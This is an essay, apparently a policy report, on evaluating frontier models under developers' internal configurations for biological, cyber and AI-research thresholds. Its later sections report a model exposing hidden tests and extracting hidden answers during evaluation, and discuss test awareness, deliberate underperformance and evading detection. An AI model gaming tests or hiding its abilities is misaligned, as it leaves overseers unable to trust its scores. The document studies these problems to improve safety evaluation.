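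Zhang proposes that developers record the attacker's technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. Medical researchers similarly publish their plans before a trial, so that they can't adjust the method to suit the result. Zhang wrote the scheme to describe people who misuse models, but most of it would also apply to an internal agent. Staff set the agent's permissions, inference budget and run length, which correspond to an attacker's infrastructure, money and time.

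### Working through four cases

| Threat | Relevant configuration | Do release conditions understate the risk? | Do internal conditions overstate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice seeks biological help through a public product | The product without its refusals, with a subscriber's budget, public tools and access to rival models | Yes, if refusals hide what the model knows | Yes, in budget, tools and number of agents |
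| A thief has stolen the weights | No safeguards, fine-tuning for the attack, the thief's own scaffold and computing | Yes | In private tools, but they may understate the effect of fine-tuning |
| An employee misuses internal access | Whatever that employee's access allows | Usually | Only if the test includes access that the employee lacks |
| An internal agent does AI research or acts against its instructions | The internal configuration, with its real permissions and run length | Yes | Possibly, if staff help the agent or if it would have to act covertly |

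OpenAI executives warned in June 2025 that coming models could help people with little or no scientific training make biological weapons, according to Fortune (2025). The product would refuse to help such novices, but the developer should remove those refusals for the test. The threshold decision is meant to establish whether the product needs strong safeguards, so it would be circular to conclude that it doesn't because the safeguards worked.

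The other test conditions should resemble those available to a determined subscriber. In a March 2026 study that Zhang describes, novices with access to frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who had only ordinary internet search. Testing only one company's model, even in its strongest internal configuration, would leave out the others that the novices could use. The study measured knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about whether the novices could have done the laboratory work. Dozens of agents and a computing cluster would add little to a realistic test, since a novice has neither and the hardest steps may be physical.

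A thief with stolen weights has far more freedom, since anyone who holds a model's weights can, as Zhang notes, switch off monitoring, remove its safety training and add new harmful capabilities. Testing the release configuration therefore clearly understates the risk from theft. Testing the internal configuration may understate it too, because staff seldom fine-tune a model for an attack. In other respects it will overstate the risk, because the thief wouldn't have the company's codebase or cluster, although they might also steal the scaffold, which is only software.

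The right inference budget for a test depends on what a thief would want to do with the model. Ord argues that if a model needs a lot of inference to perform well, stealing it is less attractive to someone who wants to run it at scale, because they would still have to pay for the computing. That cost matters less if the thief needs good answers to only a few questions about a weapon. Zhang also quotes Google DeepMind's view that the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons probably couldn't steal well-protected weights. Anyone who could steal them is likely to have substantial resources, so the test should assume a large budget.

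The risk of theft also affects when to test. METR points out that a company can stop internal use or withdraw a public product, but once it has trained a model, the weights can be stolen even if nobody uses them. Testing just before internal use might be too late to decide how well to protect the weights.

An employee's options depend on their access. A helpful-only model would matter a great deal to someone planning a biological attack, while the company's training cluster would hardly matter. A large budget and many agents would be more useful for a cyberattack. Kwon and Casper add that an employee who can reconfigure an internal system could use its wide access to cause harm. If an employee can use only the ordinary product, testing the release configuration may be enough. A test that combines a helpful-only model, an unlimited budget and every internal permission will overstate the risk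 unless somebody has all of these. This is one reason Maheshwari and colleagues want regulators to learn how many people have each level of access.

Maheshwari and colleagues think a company need only show that internal use adds little to the risk from public AI systems and other available tools, not that it is free of risk. This standard focuses attention on what is different about internal models. It also means internal models could become more dangerous every year and still pass, as long as public models kept up.

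The case for internal conditions is strongest for an agent that does AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly define their thresholds for such work by its effect inside the company, and Anthropic allows the models to cost up to about five times as much as the researchers they would replace. A test under release conditions would leave out the company's code, its computing cluster and probably much of the budget. The main risk of testing under internal conditions is that staff might help the agent when it gets stuck, which would make it look more capable than it is.

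Choosing the conditions is harder for an agent that acts against its instructions. Maheshwari and colleagues divide the risk into means, motive and opportunity, and count the ability to avoid detection as part of the means. A model that solves difficult research problems when it works openly may be unable to insert a subtle flaw into a colleague's code while appearing to do its job. A high score on ordinary internal work could therefore overstate the danger, or understate it if the model deliberately held back.

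The agent's exact permissions matter a great deal. In his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, Adler warns that AI companies use their own models to secure the systems they run on. An agent with access to its own safeguards has opportunities that no customer's chatbot does, and a test that leaves out this access would miss them.

### Three other standards

A developer could keep its ordinary tests and add a safety margin. This takes little extra work and preserves comparisons with older models and rival companies. But the elicitation gap varies so much between tasks that a single margin would be too small for some and needlessly large for others. Changing the harness added 36 points to Astra's score on one set of puzzles, while much larger inference budgets added almost nothing to scores on medical conversations.

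A developer could instead forecast the gap for each kind of task. Goemans and colleagues think this is most promising for larger inference budgets, because the gains sometimes follow regular curves. Gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate, and even the current effect of restricted data and specialised hardware is difficult to establish. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that safety decisions can't yet rely heavily on forecasts. A margin is therefore more reasonable for a cyber test run in a good public scaffold than for AI research, where private code and computing may account for much of the gap.

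Adler proposes the more demanding standard that companies test the most capable versions of their models. He is especially concerned about task-specific versions, which a developer trains to find out how capable a model can become at a dangerous task, such as designing a novel bioweapon. Testing under internal conditions would miss what such training could reveal, even if it copied employees' set-up perfectly, because employees have no everyday use for a model trained to design bioweapons.

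Adler wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions, and that its public reports didn't make clear whether it was doing so. Fortune (2025) reports that he criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models after it revised its framework in April 2025. The revised framework still calls for fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. Adler says companies that can't or won't adopt the full standard could make many smaller improvements.

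One reader replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist at release, because people keep building better scaffolds. Adler broadly agreed, but answered that companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either. His answer supports a modest rule that is easy to check, which is that a company should test any stronger version it already has. It helps less with versions the company would have to build, because the company still has to decide how much effort is enough.

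The full standard also creates a safety risk. If merely possessing a powerful model is a risk, as METR argues, then so is training a version that is unusually good at designing weapons. The developer would have to guard that version at least as carefully as the original, and perhaps delete it after the test. The risk seems worth taking when the threat is a thief with stolen weights, who could do the same training. It is much harder to justify when the threat is a novice who can use only the public product.

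The last alternative is to judge a model by what it does in real internal work. Anthropic already does this in part for AI research. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest a longer list of measures, including:

- the share of engineering tasks in the company's own codebase that the model can complete
- the computing spent on experiments that AI designed and coded, compared with those that people designed and coded
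- spending on inference for AI research, compared with researchers' salaries
- the results of AI systems, people and mixed teams on matched research tasks

The first three come from actual operations. The fourth, a matched comparison, is closer to an ordinary experiment and best separates the model's contribution from everything else.

Like Anthropic's measure of its own pace, observed effects lag behind new models, even if staff adopt them at once. Suppose a new model doubles the pace of research on the day staff start using it, and the company tracks the average pace over the previous six months. After *t* months of the faster pace, for *t* up to six, the average will be

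1 + *t*/6

times the old pace. After three months it will be only 1.5 times as high. It will reach 2 after six months, by which time the company will have made a full year of ordinary progress. If the company acts at 1.25 instead, it will detect the change after six weeks, but random variation will cause more false alarms.

The problem is worse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, because the effect that would confirm the danger is an attack. Covert sabotage might have no visible effect until much later. Observed effects can help check whether earlier tests underestimated a model, and they can justify raising a safeguard level, but a developer shouldn't clear a new model just because none have appeared yet.

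### Facts and acceptable error

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how much better a model performs with the developer's private tools than in a good public scaffold, how quickly outsiders copy internal methods, how many employees can use a helpful-only model, and how much a typical change to the internal set-up adds. Better data could largely settle these questions, but companies hold most of it. Charnock and colleagues argue that policymakers can't assess the risks of internal models without this data.

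People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much error to accept. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, *H* the expected harm if it has and the developer does nothing, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, the developer should act when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

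Someone who thinks a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability of a crossing passes 10%, while someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should act once the probability passes 1%. If both look at the same test and put the probability at 5%, only the second should act. A more realistic test would help only if it moved the probability enough to change one of those decisions.

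The values of *H* and *F* also depend on the safeguard and on the developer's plans. Monitoring an agent's actions is a small burden, so weak evidence can justify it. Halting development is a much larger one. Releasing a model's weights makes a mistake more serious, because nobody can take the weights back. A developer could tighten internal monitoring after one worrying result, refuse to release the weights and still continue its research without contradicting itself.

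Developers have a conflict of interest when they make this trade-off. A false alarm delays their products and research, while much of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on other people. METR argues that companies developing powerful models in secret expose the public to these risks without its knowledge or consent. Even if a developer's tests exactly matched its internal conditions and it honestly estimated the probability that a model had crossed the threshold, it might therefore still wait too long to act.

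## How would an assessment under internal conditions be carried out?

No developer appears to have published a complete procedure for testing a model in the configurations its own staff use. Safety frameworks and research proposals already contain most of the parts, and a developer could combine them in seven steps:

1. List the internal configurations. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues already ask developers to report what internal models do, what permissions they have and how many people have each level of access.
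2. Choose the strongest relevant configuration for each threat model. Delaney and colleagues let developers concentrate on the highest-risk system. Making a separate choice for each threat model is an extension of that idea.
3. Run the same tasks at several inference budgets. METR (2026) describes how to measure and compare the resulting curves.
4. Extend the curve to the largest relevant budget. This step is inferred, and Goemans and colleagues caution against relying heavily on such forecasts in safety decisions.
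5. Add a safety margin. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one in the form of "alert thresholds", which a model reaches before the capability threshold itself.
6. Decide whether the model may have reached the threshold, as every framework requires.
7. Name the changes that require a new test. Several published rules cover new models, but triggers for scaffolds and budgets are mostly inferred.

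### Choosing a configuration

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its newest model could replace its researchers. All the numbers in this example are invented. Staff use the model in three configurations:

| | Coding assistant | Research agents | Security testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | One agent | Up to 20 agents with shared notes | One agent |
| Refusals | All in place | Lifted for AI research | Removed |
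| Largest budget for a task that takes a person one day | $200 | $25,000 | $500 |
| Longest run | 2 hours | 4 days | 8 hours |
| Tools | Code repository | Code repository, computing cluster, training runs | Security tools in a sealed environment |
| Staff with access | 2,000 | 150 | 12 |

The developer should test the research agents, because they have the most computing power and the access that AI research requires. An employee planning a cyberattack might prefer the security version, so this threat needs a separate test.

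Google may use evidence of its own progress to judge whether a model has reached its AI research thresholds. It gives a good reason for this. Outsiders may work much harder than Google's testers to get dangerous help from a model, but Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself. It also expects faster progress to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone".

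### The budget ceiling

Under Anthropic's AI research threshold, models can cost up to five times as much as the researchers they would replace. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, the ceiling for work that takes the researcher *d* days is

5 × $2,000 × *d*

The ceiling for work that takes a person one day is therefore $10,000 of inference, even if the agents need four days to do it.

Staff in the example have spent up to $25,000 on a one-day task, but a success costing more than the $10,000 ceiling wouldn't count towards replacing a researcher. If staff had never spent more than $3,000, the developer should still test or forecast performance at budgets up to $10,000, because the threshold concerns what the models could do at that cost. The ceiling doesn't apply to an agent that acts against its instructions. The relevant limit for that threat is the largest budget the agent actually gets.

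A budget of $10,000 is high but plausible, since the top tenth of users in OpenAI's research organisation spend more than $7,000 a day. Models typically need far less. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as people on tasks the models complete half the time. That would be $60 for a task that costs $2,000 when a person does it, so a test that stopped at typical spending would leave most of the permitted spending range untested.

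Other cost limits are stricter. Google's highest AI research threshold requires a model to automate the work of any of its AI research teams at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", which would put the ceiling near $2,000. METR's template for safety frameworks has a similar limit for cyberattacks, where the model can't cost more than human experts. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* uses a factor of five in its definition of AI that outperforms top human experts.

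METR has a measure that fits these clauses well. Let *s*ₐ(*x*) be the score an agent achieves with *x* dollars and *s*ₕ(*x*) the score a person achieves with the same amount. The "expenditure horizon" is the largest *x* at which

*s*ₐ(*x*) ≥ *s*ₕ(*x*)

As The Decoder explains, the agent does better below that budget and the person does better above it. Google's clause is close to this comparison. For Anthropic's, a developer could replace the left side with *s*ₐ(5*x*), so that the agent gets five times the person's budget. The measure has no finite value if the agent does better at every budget, and it is unstable if the two curves rise at similar rates.

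### Running the tasks

The developer picks 50 problems from its past research that each took a researcher about a day. It checks that the solutions weren't in the model's training data and removes them from the files the agents can read. The agents make four attempts at each problem at each of three budgets, without help from staff:

| Budget per attempt | Successes in 200 attempts | Score | Maximum cost |
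|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 28 | 14% | $2,000 |
| $100 | 52 | 26% | $20,000 |
| $1,000 | 76 | 38% | $200,000 |

The same test at $10,000 per attempt would cost up to $2 million, which is the main reason to forecast that score first.

METR recommends telling an agent its budget and how the testers will score its work, because someone with a week to spend would tackle a problem differently from someone with a day. Each budget therefore needs its own runs, since stopping a $1,000 run after the first $100 may give a lower score than a run planned for $100. METR also thinks the budget should include all costs, such as computing for experiments, which matters if the agents run many more experiments than a researcher would.

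### Extending the curve

Each tenfold increase in the budget adds 12 points, so a straight line gives a forecast of 50% at $10,000.

Suppose each measured score has a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent. The standard error of the forecast is then

4 × √(1/3 + 2²/2) ≈ 6 points

The 1/3 comes from averaging three measurements. The other term reflects uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with distance from the middle measurement, which is at $100. The forecast for $10,000 is two tenfold steps away, and its 95% interval is about 38% to 62%. A forecast for $100,000 would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

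These figures assume the line stays straight. METR reports that many studies find roughly straight lines when they plot scores against the logarithm of spending, but that there may be no consistent pattern. If nothing can automatically check the agents' answers, extra attempts may soon stop helping, and the score might level off at 40%. If a successful experiment needs a minimum amount of work, as AISI's simulated network attack did, the score could instead jump to 65%. The standard error doesn't account for either possibility.

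One attempt at each of the 50 problems with the full $10,000 would provide a check and cost up to $500,000. If the agents solved 27 problems (54%), the standard error would be about 7 points. That result would make a plateau at 40% look unlikely but wouldn't rule out a true score of 60%.

### The margin and the decision

Before the test, the developer decided that a score of 60% within the cost ceiling would indicate that the model had reached the capability threshold. The developer also needs a lower alert threshold. Google sets its alert thresholds to flag a model that may reach the capability threshold before the next assessment, so the margin between the two thresholds has to allow for improvements between tests as well as errors in the current test.

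In the example, the developer has retested older models and found that better scaffolds and tools add about 3 points a month. It tests every three months, so it allows 9 points for these improvements and another 6 for the standard error of the forecast. The margin is 15 points and the alert threshold is 45%.

The forecast of 50% is above the alert threshold, but the measured 38% at $1,000 is below it. Without the forecast, the developer would have cleared the model even with the margin.

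The probability of a crossing also depends on the date. If the forecast error is the only uncertainty, there is about a 5% chance that the true score is already 60% or more. After three months of expected improvement, the central estimate will be 59% and the chance will be about 43%. A developer that acts once the probability passes 10%, and doesn't plan to test again for three months, should act on the 43% figure rather than today's 5%.

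The cost clause can also change the outcome. At Google's ceiling of roughly $2,000, the same line gives a score of about 42%, below the alert threshold.

A developer whose model reaches an alert threshold doesn't have to declare the capability threshold met. Google assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold, then prepares a response. If the model is still far from it and the risk is acceptable, the response may include revising the alert level. The developer in the example should run the $500,000 check and, in the meantime, require human approval for training runs and strengthen protection of the model's weights. If the result is 54%, the developer should keep those safeguards and conclude that it can't rule out that the model has reached the capability threshold.

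### When to test again

Google requires a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. A later version needs another if its capabilities have materially increased and the increase could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. Google looks for such increases after further training, partly with general benchmarks. These checks focus on the model, so they could miss a new scaffold that only Google's staff use.

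METR took a broader approach when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It relied partly on an earlier finding about GPT-5 because it saw no risk-critical changes to "affordances, architectures or training incentives". Affordances include a model's tools and permissions, so changing these internally could require a new assessment even if the weights stayed the same.

Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that is sooner. The developer in the example could adopt that schedule and add four triggers of its own:

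- Staff start using new weights, including a fine-tuned version of the model.
- The agents get a kind of access they didn't have in the test.
- A new scaffold raises the score on the $100 runs by 9 points or more.
- The price of inference falls to a fifth of its old level.

The price matters because $10,000 would then buy five times as many tokens. On the measured curve, that would add about 8 points, nearly the whole allowance for improvement, without any change to the model or scaffold.

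Repeating the $100 runs costs only $20,000, so the developer can afford to do it for every major scaffold change. These runs might still miss a scaffold that helps only on expensive runs, such as one that uses a large team of agents. The 90-day limit partly protects against this.

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

Realistic conditions don't help much if testers can't tell how to interpret a success. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR had more access than a customer would, but it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

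The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

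A larger budget wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating. It might have made the problem worse by giving Sol more time to look for flaws in the tests.

The same problem could reverse the decision in the example. Suppose 16 of the 76 successes at $1,000 involved cheating. If the developer counts them as failures, the score falls to 30%, and the best-fitting line reaches only 39% at $10,000, which puts the model below the alert threshold.

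The right way of counting depends on the purpose. An agent that steals the answer hasn't done a researcher's work, but it might have been able to solve the problem honestly, so the best response is to fix the flaw and run the task again. But if the threat is an agent that breaks out of its restrictions, the exploit is itself evidence of a dangerous capability. METR also thinks the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so switching to an internal scaffold could change the score for reasons unrelated to ability.

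### Tasks that are too short

METR's estimate of over 270 hours was also far beyond the range its tasks can reliably measure. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, a stronger configuration can't raise its score much, and testers can't tell how difficult a task the model could complete.

The tasks may also be too simple in other ways. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with a codebase. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Problems from a developer's own research are closer to real work, but even a perfect score on one-day problems wouldn't show that a model could run a six-month project.

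Longer tasks quickly become expensive. For work that takes a researcher 20 days, the ceiling is $200,000 per attempt. Fifty such tasks with four attempts each would cost up to $40 million, and somebody would also have to measure how well people do on them.

The developer could use fewer tasks and grade the quality of each result, for example by how much faster a training program runs. METR says comparing such scores with the full range of human results is much more statistically efficient than recording whether the agent beat one human score. But a few tasks can't represent everything a researcher does, so the developer should also compare the results with what the agents achieve in actual research.

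### Models that recognise tests

A model might behave differently if it realises it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. Tests based on real work in the normal internal environment should be harder to recognise, which is an advantage of internal conditions. However, an agent with access to company records might still recognise a test by discovering that someone solved its problem months ago.

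The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects limited ability, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. Assessors can't tell which from the shape of the curve, because the score could stop rising with the budget in the same way whether the model has reached its limit or is holding back.

Good behaviour is hard to interpret as well. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misconduct. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It argues that ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

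### Training a model for the test

A developer can also fine-tune a copy of the model on the kind of task it wants to measure. The developer collects good solutions or sets up automatic scoring, trains the copy to succeed, and then tests it on tasks kept out of training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* concludes that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on capability. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts miss and make it harder for a model to hide what it can do.

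Suppose the developer in the example trains a copy of the model on several hundred solved research problems, and the score at $1,000 rises from 38% to 45%. Training has elicited 7 percentage points that the scaffold didn't. The developer should rerun the tests at the other budgets with the trained copy and base the decision on the new curve.

The result still isn't a strict upper bound. If the trained copy fails, the model may lack the ability, or the developer may have used too little data or a poor training method. Data will be scarcest for the longest projects, because few people have completed them and each is different. Training on automatic scores can also teach a model to fool the scorer.

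Training may give the model a new skill as well as reveal one it already had. The result could therefore overstate what a novice can get from the model, though not what a thief could, since someone with the weights could do the same training. In a weapons test, the developer would have to protect both the training data and the trained copy.

### What outside evaluators would need

In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators:

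| Level | Access to the model | Information about how it runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Can query the model, including a helpful-only version, see its reasoning and switch filters off | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Can also fine-tune the model, change how it samples its answers and see the probabilities of its output | Also the configuration of its tools and data access, and its inference settings | At least 20 working days |
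| AL3 | Can also inspect and change its internal activations | Also the design of the agent scaffold and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

The design of the scaffold is one of the main things evaluators need to reproduce internal use, but they don't get it until AL3. They don't need to see the model's activations for this. Companies can mix the levels, so a sensible arrangement for the example would combine AL2 access to the model with AL3 information about the scaffold. Evaluators would need AL3 access to the model if they also wanted to look for internal signs of deliberate underperformance.

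None of the levels specifies an inference budget. Repeating the example's test at all four budgets, with four attempts per problem, would take about $2.2 million of inference. Evaluators would also need usage records to confirm that the research agents were the strongest configuration, and access to the company's cluster or a close copy of it. They could work on the developer's premises or through its servers, using accounts that expire after the test, so they wouldn't need their own copies of the scaffold or weights.

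Time may be a more immediate problem. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The research agents in the example can spend four days on a single attempt, so evaluators with a week couldn't find a fault, fix it and run the test again.

Evaluators also need the right to publish what they find. METR says it didn't change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's review, which by informal agreement covered only confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

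### What the public and regulators could see

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. They worry that exact figures for internal computing could reveal a company's strategy or push competitors to speed up. Developers could publish relative figures instead. In the example, the public report could give the test budget as "up to five times the cost of a researcher" without revealing what the company spends on its agents.

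Delaney and colleagues would keep information about malicious employees confidential, but they consider information about AI systems that act on their own more suitable for a public summary. If the developer in the example followed both proposals, it might divide its report like this:

| Public | Regulators and outside evaluators |
|---|---|
| The threshold, the decision and the safety margin | The full analysis and any internal disagreement |
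| Scores at each relative budget, with their uncertainty | Actual budgets and usage records |
| The types of tools and the longest run | The scaffold, prompts and exact permissions |
| How often the model cheated and how the developer counted it | Transcripts, including working exploits |
| The changes that will trigger a new test | How many employees can use less restricted versions, and the controls on them |

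Existing commitments are less detailed. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions, such as details of its training methods, and aims to have independent experts review them. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A regulator told only about such cases would not see the tests in which a developer judged its model to be below the threshold. Those are the tests in which a weak configuration could have hidden a crossing.
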